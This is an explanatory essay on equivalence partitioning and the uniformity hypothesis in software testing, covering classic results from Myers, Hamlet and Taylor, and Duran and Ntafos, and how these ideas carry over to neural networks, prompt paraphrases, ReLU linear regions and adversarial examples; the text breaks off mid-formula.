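# Equivalence partitioning and neural networks: when a tested input cannot stand for untested ones

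## What equivalence partitioning is and what it assumes

Equivalence partitioning is a technique for choosing software tests. A tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes, expecting the program to handle all members of a class in the same way, and then tests the program on one or a few members of each class. That expectation often holds for ordinary programs but often fails for neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. Yet the people who build and regulate neural networks also have to judge them from a finite list of tests.

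### Too many inputs, so a few must stand for many

The usual teaching example comes from Myers (2004), *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979. A program reads three integers as the side lengths of a triangle and prints whether the triangle is equilateral (three equal sides), isosceles (two equal sides) or scalene (no equal sides). If the program stores each length as a 32-bit number, there are 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all, and those tests would not include letters or fractions. Yet a tester who cannot see the code would have to try every input to be sure of finding every error. As Myers points out, the programmer might have added a special check that labels the triangle 3842, 3842, 3842 scalene, and only that input would reveal it.

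Nobody tests that way. The tester reads the specification and looks for groups of inputs that call for the same treatment:

| Class | Chosen test | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal positive integers | 2, 2, 2 | equilateral |
| Exactly two equal, and they form a triangle | 3, 3, 4 | isosceles |
| All different, and they form a triangle | 3, 4, 5 | scalene |
| Positive integers, but two sides together do not exceed the third | 1, 2, 4 | reject |
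| Three integers, at least one of them zero or negative | −3, 4, 5 | reject |
| Anything other than three integers | 2, A, 2 | reject |

The six classes do not overlap, and together they cover everything a user could enter. Partition testing means dividing all possible inputs this way and testing one or a few members of each class. Equivalence partitioning is its best-known form.

Suppose the program passes all six tests. Myers concludes that a tester who has seen the right answer for 2, 2, 2 can reasonably assume it for 3, 3, 3, though not with certainty. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's syllabus for certified testers, *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), states more firmly that if one value in a class exposes a defect, any other value would too, and "therefore, one test for each partition is sufficient". Ostrand and Balcer (1988), in *The Category-Partition Method for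 Specifying and Generating Functional Tests*, noticed that the assumption depends on the tester's goal. A tester looking for errors assumes that any member of the class would expose the error as well as any other, while a tester trying to gain confidence assumes that if the program handles one member correctly, it will handle the rest correctly too.

Testers must judge how finely to divide the classes, and experts disagree. Kaner, in *Teaching Domain Testing*, collected published answers to the triangle problem ranging from 4 to 140 tests. Each expert had different errors in mind. Kaner therefore calls two tests equivalent only relative to a potential error, meaning that either both could reveal it or neither could. The inputs 3, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 3 are interchangeable for a tester who worries about isosceles triangles in general, but not for one who suspects that the programmer forgot to compare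 the first side with the third.

### The uniformity hypothesis

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One test from a homogeneous class settles the whole class. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote the same idea as a logical formula, which they named the uniformity hypothesis. Let D be a class and let P(x) mean that the program behaves correctly on input x. In simplified notation, the hypothesis is

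(∀v₀ ∈ D) [ P(v₀) ⟹ (∀v ∈ D) P(v) ]

If the program is right on any one member, it is right on every member. A single failure then implies that all members fail, so the formula holds exactly when D is homogeneous. Apply it to each class of a partition, with one chosen test t₁, …, tₙ per class, and the result is the general inference behind a finite set of tests:

[ P(t₁) ∧ P(t₂) ∧ … ∧ P(tₙ) ] ⟹ ∀x P(x)

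Bernot and colleagues concede that the hypothesis is strong and may look unreasonable, but they argue that testers rely on it anyway, usually without stating it. They also point out that a tester who assumes almost nothing about the program must test every input, while one who assumes the program is correct needs no tests. Practical testing falls between these extremes. An incorrect program that passes the tests has violated the hypothesis, but its test results are the same as a correct program's.

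The tester usually draws the classes from the specification, which states what the program *should* do, but the uniformity hypothesis is about what the program *does*. This difference matters a good deal for neural networks. The specification may require the same answer for 2, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 3, but that is not in itself a reason to think the program will give that answer for both.

### Boundary value analysis

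Testers have long known that some members of a class are more likely to fail than others. If the programmer typed A+B>=C instead of A+B>C, the program accepts 1, 2, 3 as a scalene triangle, although those sides lie flat on a line. The test 1, 2, 4 from the table does not catch this error. The standard remedy is boundary value analysis, in which the tester picks inputs at and just across the edges of each class, where misplaced limits show up.

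Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, use the example of a login name that must have 6 to 15 characters. The classes are lengths 0 to 5, 6 to 15, and 16 or more, and the basic version of boundary value analysis tests lengths 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. They list ten ways to get the lower limit wrong by typing the wrong comparison sign. Testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of these errors. The other two are "too short if length = 5", which a test at length 4 catches, and "too short if length ≠ 6", which needs a test at length 7.

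The method depends on order. Lengths have one, since 5 comes right before 6, so a tester can pick a value just across the edge of a class. Printer models, an example Kaner uses, and English sentences have no obvious order. Hamburg and Roman warn that, even with numbers, the basic method does not carry over directly when behaviour depends on several variables together. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) defines a boundary more loosely, as a pair of inputs that are close together but whose outputs are far apart. This definition needs only a measure of distance, and a tester can look for such pairs without knowing in advance where the classes end.

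### Why ordinary code gives the hypothesis some warrant

A natural way to write the core of the triangle program is this:

```
if a+b <= c or b+c <= a or c+a <= b:   reject
else if a == b and b == c:             "equilateral"
else if a == b or b == c or c == a:    "isosceles"
else:                                  "scalene"
```

The inputs 2, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 3 give the same results in the same comparisons and reach the same line. If that line prints the wrong word, it does so for both inputs. Dobslaw and colleagues note that the original formulations defined the members of a class only as inputs that sent the program down the same path. *Input Partitioning*, a set of university course notes, still teaches that members of a class should execute the same statements in the same order. Hamlet and Taylor observe that the natural triangle program has one path for each possible output, so here the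 classes in the specification match the paths in the code.

So the hypothesis has a mechanism behind it that anyone with the code can inspect. A special check for 3842 would appear in the code as an extra line.

The warrant can still fail. If the code above runs in a language where 32-bit sums wrap around to negative numbers, three sides of 2,000,000,000 make a+b equal −294,967,296. That is less than c, so the program rejects a valid equilateral triangle. The specification put this input in the same class as 2, 2, 2, but the two take different paths through the code. Even inputs that share a path may not all be handled correctly. Myers describes a programmer who tests whether two numbers are close by writing a−b < c, forgetting the absolute value. With c = 2, the program correctly accepts 10 and 9 as close, but it also wrongly accepts 1 and 10 through the same branch. Path arguments make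 uniformity plausible, but even for ordinary programs, Hamlet and Taylor found that passing a few partition tests adds little confidence.

### Networks, prompts and sampled answers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It turns its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative result with zero. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

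A network trained to name triangles would contain no line that compares a with b. In a plain network, every input passes through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so grouping inputs by "same path" puts them all in one class and is no longer informative. The nearest substitute for a path is the linear region, a set of inputs on which the network computes a single linear function. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) similarly argues that branch coverage, the usual measure of how much of a program's code a set of tests has exercised, does not apply directly to prompts because natural language is too unstructured.

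A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, the surrounding software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. The result is called a sampled output, and a second run on the same prompt may give a different one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The network gives each token i a score zᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 88% and 12% at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token, but *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues,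 2025) reports that even this setting does not always produce the same answer twice.

A single passed run is therefore weaker evidence than it was for the triangle program. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as a wrong answer. Dobslaw and colleagues recommend basing verdicts on repeated runs, with a pass rule that suits the requirement. A strict data format requirement should pass only if every run meets it, while a politeness requirement might pass if most runs do. Comparing two wordings of a prompt also requires statistics. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) draws 100 answers to each query from a pool of 1,000 and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

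### Shared meaning as the class

Here is one question in five wordings:

- What is the capital of Australia?
- Which city is Australia's capital?
- Name the capital city of Australia.
- whats teh capital of australia
- Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?

A user can ask for the capital of Australia in many ways, and the right answer is always Canberra. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring models, typically contains only one of these wordings, its canonical prompt. A tester who tries only that prompt and concludes that the model will answer correctly however a user asks is applying equivalence partitioning to prompts. The equivalence class is the set of meaning-preserving rewordings, that is, changes of wording, spelling, format or language that should not change the right response.

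Checking whether two sentences mean the same thing takes more work than checking whether 3, 3, 3 belongs in the same class as 2, 2, 2, which takes only arithmetic. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write paraphrases of benchmark questions and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used a language model to check that each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second model to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, agreement ranged from 92% to 98% depending on the dataset. Even after these checks, the classes contain a few paraphrases whose equivalence is doubtful.

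The definitions vary as well. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) separates sentences that keep the same meaning from prompts that keep only the same task or correct response. "Which city houses Australia's federal parliament?" would fall in the second, wider kind of class. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) counts prompts as equivalent if they are identical or "sufficiently similar". An equivalence relation in the mathematical sense must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Sufficient similarity is not transitive, since a series of small rewordings can end in a different question, and classes built on it can overlap.

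*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats requests that a model might refuse as equivalent only if they share the same intent, difficulty, content in any answer, and expected decision to comply or refuse. The last condition depends on what a typical safety-trained model would do, so the definition of the class includes a prediction about behaviour. Without that prediction, though, a tester could hardly call two borderline requests equivalent for safety purposes.

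None of these definitions provides the mechanism that the triangle program had. Inputs that share a meaning should get the same answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether the model gives it.

### Three claims about a class

"The model gets this question right" can mean at least three things once it covers wordings that nobody tried. Call a prompt a failure if its elicitation probability for the wrong behaviour is above some agreed limit. Then the claims are:

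1. Every member of the class behaves alike. This is the uniformity hypothesis, and with one pass in hand it means the class contains no failures.
2. The class has a low failure rate. An input drawn from a stated distribution over the class is a failure with probability at most ε, for some small number ε.
3. Nobody searching the class can find a failure, given a stated amount of effort and a stated level of access to the system.

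Myers's booby-trapped triangle program shows how they differ. The class of equilateral triangles with 32-bit sides has 2,147,483,647 members, and the program fails on only one, the triangle with sides of 3842, so the members do not all behave alike. If every member is equally likely, the failure rate is low, below one in two billion. But the rate depends on the operational distribution, which is how often each input occurs in real use. In a workshop that makes triangular frames 3842 millimetres on a side, the program may fail every day. The failure is easy to find by reading the code, but someone typing in random triangles will almost certainly never find it.

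If all members behave alike and one of them has passed, the other two claims follow. A low failure rate supports much weaker conclusions. If one input in a million fails, three million independent random draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and someone who uses the system's earlier responses to choose inputs may need far fewer.

Different test results bear on different claims. Faghih and colleagues score a model both by its average accuracy over all wordings of a question and by the share of questions it gets right in every wording. The average estimates the success rate for the kind of paraphrase their procedure generates, while the stricter score checks for uniformity across the few wordings they tried. Neither score measures resistance to someone trying to provoke errors, because they did not try to provoke any. Hamlet and Taylor made a similar distinction for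 ordinary software. They argued that building confidence in daily use requires tests that resemble daily use, while finding failures requires unusual inputs, and that the two sets of tests may have little in common. If a deliberate search finds a failing prompt in a class where another prompt has passed, the class is not uniform, but this doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure.

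## Theory: what partition testing can show for ordinary programs

Software researchers were already arguing about the uniformity hypothesis in the 1970s. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) recounts Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Goodenough and Gerhart disagreed, and in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) they proved that a properly structured test can show that a program has no errors. Much of the later dispute is about what it takes to know that a test is properly structured.

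### Reliable criteria and revealing classes

A test criterion is a rule for choosing tests, such as "run every line at least once" or "take one input from each class". Usually many different test sets satisfy it. Goodenough and Gerhart defined two properties:

- A criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program.
- It is *valid* if, whenever the program is incorrect, at least one test set that satisfies it exposes a failure.

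If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing a single test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. If the program were incorrect, validity means that some satisfying set would fail, and reliability means that all of them would then fail, so the program could not have passed any of them.

Morell and Hamlet (1981), in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, repeat Weyuker and Ostrand's objection that, for any given program, every criterion is already reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no satisfying set exposes, so all the sets pass and the criterion is reliable. If it is not reliable, some sets pass and others fail, and the failing ones make it valid. The difficulty is getting both properties at once. Take the criterion "test only 2, 2, 2" for the triangle program. Only one test set satisfies it, so it is reliable.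 To show that it is also valid, the tester would have to rule out that the program is right on 2, 2, 2 but wrong on some other input, which is what the testing was supposed to find out. Zhu and colleagues add that, as Howden showed in 1976, no computable criterion meets both requirements in general.

*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) shifted attention from whole criteria to single classes. It called a class revealing if it has the property that Hamlet and Taylor later named homogeneity. Morell and Hamlet place its method among those that aim to show the absence of particular kinds of error rather than full correctness. A tester has a better chance of supporting this smaller claim.

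Even for tiny programs, natural classes can fail to be revealing. Morell and Hamlet give this faulty program for finding the larger of two numbers:

```
if a > b:   max = a
else:       max = -a
```

The program has two paths. The input a = 1, b = −1 takes the upper path, and a = −1, b = 1 takes the lower path. The program correctly returns 1 for both. Together these tests run every line, branch and path, but for a = 2, b = 5 the program wrongly returns −2. The second test missed the fault because the tester happened to choose a member of the lower class for which −a equals b.

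### Hamlet and Taylor's theorem

Hamlet and Taylor asked what a perfect partition would look like, one in which the program really does treat all members of a class the same. They built it in three steps:

1. Group the inputs by the output that the specification requires.
2. Group them again by the output that the program actually produces, with an extra group for inputs on which it produces none, for instance because it never stops.
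3. Intersect the two groupings, so that all members of a class share both a required output and an actual one.

For the triangle program with Myers's hidden check for 3842, and leaving aside the inputs it should reject, the result is:

| Required output | Program prints "equilateral" | Program prints "isosceles" | Program prints "scalene" |
|---|---|---|---|
| equilateral | all equilateral triangles but one | empty | 3842, 3842, 3842 |
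| isosceles | empty | all isosceles triangles | empty |
| scalene | empty | empty | all scalene triangles |

The program is right on every input in a diagonal cell and wrong on every input in any other cell, so every cell is homogeneous. The theorem is that a test with one input from each non-empty cell succeeds if and only if the program is correct.

A correct program passes any test. Conversely, suppose all the tests pass. The off-diagonal cells must be empty, because any input in one would have failed. Every input x therefore lies in a diagonal cell, from which the tester has tried some input t. The specification requires the same output for x and t, and the program produces the same output for both. Since that output is correct for t, it is also correct for x.

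Hamlet and Taylor call this partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". They point out that the tests in the diagonal cells added no evidence that the program is correct, because it is correct by definition once the tester knows that the off-diagonal cells are empty. Nobody can establish that those cells are empty by drawing inputs and never landing in one. A tester with only the specification can see the table's rows but not its columns, and so can't identify the cell containing 3842.

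Knowing that the classes are perfectly homogeneous and that the tests have covered all of them amounts to a proof of correctness, which makes testing unnecessary. But if a large class may mix successes and failures, the tester still has to find the failures inside it, which may be as hard as it was without the classes. After a failure in the field, one can always define a finer division that would have separated the failing input from the tested one, but Hamlet and Taylor compare this to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

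The dilemma is weaker than it may look, because a "mixed" class can have a low or high proportion of failing inputs. If 90% of its inputs fail, a single test will probably expose the problem. How much an imperfect partition helps therefore depends on the proportion of failing inputs in each class.

### Partition testing against random testing

The natural baseline for partition testing is random testing, which draws inputs from the whole input space and ignores the classes. In their textbooks, Myers judged random testing probably the poorest method, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it in 1978 for a program's final tests. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), this disagreement prompted Duran and Ntafos to compare random and partition testing by simulation in 1984. They measured the probability that a set of tests finds at least one failure.

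Let θ be the program's failure rate. One random test passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. So random testing finds a failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

In partition testing, the tester draws nᵢ inputs from class i, which has its own failure rate θᵢ. The probability of finding a failure is

1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

If a random input falls in class i with probability pᵢ, the rates satisfy θ = Σᵢ pᵢθᵢ. For a fair comparison, the nᵢ must add up to n.

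Suppose a partition has ten equally likely classes with one test each, the overall failure rate is 0.01, and all the failures are in one class. That class holds a tenth of the inputs, so its own failure rate is 0.1. Nine of the partition tests cannot fail, and the tenth fails with probability 0.1. Ten random tests find a failure with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. This is the best case for the partition. If the failures were spread evenly over the ten classes, both methods would have about a 0.096 probability of finding a failure.

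The gap widens when every input in one class can fail. With ten classes and a failure rate of 0.1, all of it in one class, partition testing is certain to find a failure, while ten random tests find one with probability 0.65. With K classes and a failure rate of 1/K, the random tester's chance approaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, as K grows. Hamlet and Taylor give this as the limiting ratio, so random testing is still about 63% as effective as partition testing under the assumptions most favourable to partitioning, with equally likely classes. To get near that limit, a tester needs roughly as many classes as there are inputs per failure, or about a million classes for a program that fails once in a million inputs. With 50 classes and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.98.

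Real classes are not equally likely, so Duran and Ntafos drew the class probabilities at random. They used 25 or 50 classes with one test each. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98% and otherwise had a rate below 4.9%. They found little difference between partition and random testing. In one case, 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 partition tests, so random testing would be the better choice if devising the classes took more work than seven extra tests.

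Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the result came from the choice of parameters, so they varied how many classes had high failure rates, how high those rates were, and how low the others were. Partition testing was always more effective, but by their measure random testing stayed at least 80% as effective. The average failure rate in the original set-up was about 0.04, far too high for released software, so they built further models. In one, they made the classes with high failure rates less likely to receive a random input, and random testing's relative effectiveness fell as low as 77%. In another, they compared a version where those classes failed on 90 to 100% of inputs with one where they failed on 20 to 100%. Partition testing was at most 22% less effective in the second, less homogeneous version.

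They concluded that homogeneity matters less than testers had assumed. Partitioning helps when it sends more tests to places where failures are likely, and a few classes with unusually high failure rates are more useful than many homogeneous classes with ordinary failure rates. They proposed "suspicion testing", in which testers concentrate on routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that changed late in the design, or that their own programmers felt uneasy about. This works only if the suspicions are sound, and the simulations cannot show how often they are.

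Even with perfect classes, partition testing can be less efficient than random testing if each test takes too long. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, imagined a tester who has perfectly homogeneous classes and tests each exactly once. They measured progress by the share of all inputs that lie in a class with at least one test. To be sure of reaching a share x sooner than random testing, this tester can take at most 1/(ex(1 − x)) times as long per test, where e is about 2.718. At x = 90%, the factor is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the perfect tester takes more than 41 milliseconds per test, random testing is expected to reach 90% first.

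### Proportional sampling and uncertain failure rates

Partition testing can also do much worse than random testing when failures sit in a large class that receives too few tests. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed this in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, the first formal analysis of the two methods. They also found that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests.

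Chen and Yu (1994) removed the requirement of equal sizes. Under their rule, called proportional sampling, the number of tests in each class is proportional to the size of the class. Suppose one class holds 10% of the inputs and another holds 90%, the overall failure rate is 0.01, and the tester can afford ten tests. The chances of finding a failure are:

| Where all the failures are | Ten random tests | Five tests in each class | One test in the small class, nine in the large |
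|---|---|---|---|
| Small class | 9.6% | 41% | 10% |
| Large class | 9.6% | 5.4% | 9.6% |

Splitting the tests equally greatly raises the chance of finding a failure if the failures are in the small class, and roughly halves it otherwise. Proportional sampling, which sets nᵢ = npᵢ, never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The probability that all its tests pass is the n-th power of ∏ᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^pᵢ. That product is a weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, so it cannot exceed their weighted arithmetic mean, which is 1 − θ.

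The guarantee holds only if the classes do not overlap, the tester draws inputs independently and uniformly within each class, and proportional allocation gives each class a whole number of tests, which it often does not. Chen and colleagues report a later proof that proportional sampling is the only allocation that provides this guarantee for every program. When exact proportions are impossible, they suggest giving each class one test and then repeatedly adding a test to whichever class has the lowest ratio of tests to inputs.

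Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling forces partition testing, the stronger method, to imitate random testing, the weaker one. Chen and colleagues reply that the partition still guarantees a test in every class, however small, so the chance of finding a failure is never below the highest failure rate of any class. Random testing may miss a small class with a high failure rate. They claim only that proportional sampling is safe for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are, not that it is the best allocation. The gains are modest. When Chan and colleagues tried a refined version in 1999 on published programs with planted errors, it beat random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at most.

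Gutjahr's *Partition Testing vs. Random Testing* (1999) made a more favourable case for partitioning than earlier comparisons, which had fixed the failure rate of each class. Testers do not know these rates, so Gutjahr treated them as random variables and found that fixing them had systematically favoured random testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing with k classes can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

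A simple case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose there are ten classes, each with an independent 1% chance of failing on all its members, and one class receives almost all random inputs. Ten random tests then nearly always land in that class. Its members all behave alike, so the ten tests have about a 1% chance of finding a failure, the same as a single test. One test in each class gives ten separate chances, or 9.6% in total. Partitioning does best here because the classes are homogeneous and very unequal in size, which may well describe a program with one common function and many rare ones.

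Gutjahr's result partly restores the value of homogeneity, which Hamlet and Taylor's simulations had called into question. It depends on the assumption that a rare class is as likely to be broken as a common one. It also counts every failure equally, so a fault that almost no user will meet matters as much as one that everybody will. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) also defends partition testing and argues that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are wrong.

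### What a run of passed tests supports

All these comparisons concern the chance of finding a failure. When no test fails, the same formula gives a limit on how bad the program can be. If its failure rate is θ, then n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Choose a small number α, such as 0.05, and ask which failure rates would make an unbroken run of passes at least that likely. The largest of them is

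θ = 1 − α^(1/n)

This is the zero-failure bound, at confidence 1 − α. A bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence requires n to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. At 95% confidence the bound is approximately 3/n, so 100 passes support a failure rate below about 3%. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that 99% confidence in a rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million passes.

The 95% figure describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, 3,000 tests in a row would pass at most about 5% of the time. The probability that this particular program's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

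Each test must be an independent draw from the distribution that the claim is about. Running an ordinary program on 2, 2, 2 three thousand times gives only one observation about the input space. Someone or something must also judge every output correctly. Hamlet and Taylor consider this the main practical obstacle, since few programs come with an automatic way to check millions of answers. If the programmer changes the program, tests that the old version passed don't support a bound on the new version without further argument.

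The zero-failure bound does not apply directly to partition tests, because the tester chooses how to divide them among the classes. Chen and colleagues, drawing on Nair and colleagues, define an equivalent failure rate ρ: the failure rate at which n random tests would have the same chance of finding a failure as the n partition tests do. If every partition test passes, the bound applies to ρ, and the true failure rate θ may be larger. If all the failures in the two-class example above are in the large class and θ is 0.01, five tests in each class give a ρ of about 0.0056. If the tester instead ran 1,000 tests and put 999 of them in the small class, ρ would be about 0.00001, and all 1,000 would very likely pass. Under proportional sampling, ρ is never smaller than θ, so a bound on ρ is also a bound on θ.

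Hamlet and Taylor consider a specification-based partition with 100 classes and one test in each. They conclude that if every test passes, the tester can have high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. That figure treats the partition test as roughly equivalent to a random one. If the tester could instead assume that every class is homogeneous, the same 100 passes would justify concluding that the program is correct.

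Making a separate claim about each class takes even more tests. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate within one class is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 draws from that class. For 100 classes, that is about 300,000 draws, and more if the 95% confidence must apply to all 100 claims together. Hamlet and Taylor found the same pattern in a second model, which they consider less secure, and called the strategy "divide and founder".

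### Seeking failures and building confidence

Testers usually look for failures, fix what they find, and release the program when they stop finding any. Hamlet and Taylor object mainly to releasing it on that basis. If a set of hash-table tests exposes a bug and the programmer fixes it, there is little reason to think that passing those tests now is much evidence about the rest of the program.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares what it calls debug testing, which looks for bugs, with operational testing, which uses inputs drawn as they would occur in daily work. The measure is how often the program fails in use after the programmer has fixed everything the tests found. A method can be excellent at finding failures and still deliver an unreliable program. Suppose one bug affects 1 in 100 daily inputs and another affects 1 in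 10 million, but the rarer bug sits on a boundary that testers always check. A method that always finds the boundary bug and never the common one has a perfect score for finding at least one failure, but the program still fails on 1% of daily inputs.

Operational testing tends to find the common bug first, and it produces the draws that the zero-failure bound needs, but it is a poor way to look for rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses will almost never turn up in 3,000 draws, and Hamlet and Taylor concede that only a partition designed around such failures can target them. Frankl and colleagues found that either operational or debug testing can deliver the more reliable program, depending on the case. They grant that if a debug testing method is very likely to find a failure when there is one, finding none is reassuring. But this depends on the testers' ideas about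 where bugs lie, and evidence for those ideas is thin.

Chen and colleagues note difficulties with the operational distribution: developers of a new product often do not know how people will use it, use changes over time, and different customers use the same software differently.

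## Theory: why a neural network need not treat similar inputs alike

Each unit in a neural network is either on or off for a given input. The list of units that are on is the closest thing the network has to a path like those in the triangle program's code. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat these on/off states as the counterpart of the true/false conditions in ordinary code.

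### Regions where a network is linear

The most common kind of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs its total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. Sun and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, x and y, and three first-layer units whose totals are 4x + y, −2y and −x + y. For the input (0, 1) the totals are 1, −2 and 1, so the first and third units are on and the second is off. For (0.1, 0.5) the totals are 0.9, −1 and 0.4, which give the same pattern.

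While that pattern holds, the layer outputs 4x + y, 0 and −x + y. One unit in the next layer adds twice the first output to the third, so its total is 7x + 3y. Another unit's total is 17x − 2y, which is −2 at (0, 1) and 0.7 at (0.1, 0.5). The two inputs therefore have the same pattern in the first layer but different patterns in the second.

Here, a region is the set of all inputs that share one on/off pattern across every layer. Within a region, the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of "linear region" in use that do not agree with one another.

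A network with N units has 2ᴺ possible on/off patterns, but some may never occur. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a 2023 survey, gives an example in which three units read two inputs. Each unit switches between on and off at a line, and three lines divide a plane into at most 7 regions, so at least one of the 8 patterns never occurs. A single layer of N units can produce all 2ᴺ patterns if it reads at least N inputs. Adding layers can also multiply the regions. In a construction by Montúfar and colleagues, which the survey describes, four units fold the interval from 0 to 1 into a zigzag of four segments, and the next layer folds each segment into four again. Ten such layers have 40 units in total and divide the interval into 4¹⁰ regions, which is over a million.

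Networks in practice have far fewer regions than this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that when the weights start out random, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. They also showed that slight random changes to a zigzag network's weights destroy most of its folds. When they trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training. Their *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) estimates that a network with N units and d inputs has about Nᵈ/d! regions in total on average, whatever its depth, when N is much larger than d. For 96 units and two inputs, that is 96²/2, or 4,608. When they trained networks of this size to memorise random points,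 the total stayed within a small multiple of that number.

A tester could run 4,608 tests. But networks that process images have far more than two inputs, and once the inputs outnumber the units, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is again 2ᴺ. A single layer of 96 units with 784 pixels as input has 2⁹⁶ regions, unless some of the boundaries line up. That is also the number of possible inputs to the triangle program, and far too many to test. Stargalla and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm can count the regions exactly for every network, even with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

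Even one test per region would not be enough, because inputs in the same region can get different labels. A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Within a region, every score is a linear function of the input, and two linear functions can cross. If the score for "cat" is 7x + 3y and the score for "dog" is 5, the label changes along the line 7x + 3y = 5, and a test on one side of that line does not show how the network labels inputs on the other side. Because the scores are linear, an analyst can check a whole region by mathematical proof instead of testing.

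Regions give some reason to let a tested input stand for untested ones very close to it. Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its region was, on average, between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units in the network. For a network with 192 units, that is between about 0.002 and 0.008. Inputs closer together than this probably share a region and are unlikely to get different labels.

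A straight line between two distant inputs can cross many regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a way to find every region that a line crosses. In three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the line from a black image to a test image crossed an average of about 2,600 to 14,000 regions, depending on the network. They also examined a network that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Along one line of possible positions for the other aircraft, the network advised "weak left" at every sampled point. The exact method found a stretch in the middle, missed by the sample, where the network advised "strong left".

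### Small changes that add up

For images, a natural equivalence class is the set of pictures that look the same as a given one. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) call a network's decision on an image safe if the network gives the same label throughout a surrounding region in which a person would see no relevant difference. In other words, the uniformity hypothesis holds in that region. The region contains a finite number of images because each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so Huang and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search is possible but impractical. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. If each can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, there are up to 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ versions of the image.

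An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs although a person sees no relevant difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such inputs can exist even for a single linear unit. The unit multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products. If each value changes by a small amount ηᵢ, the total changes by

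Σᵢ wᵢηᵢ

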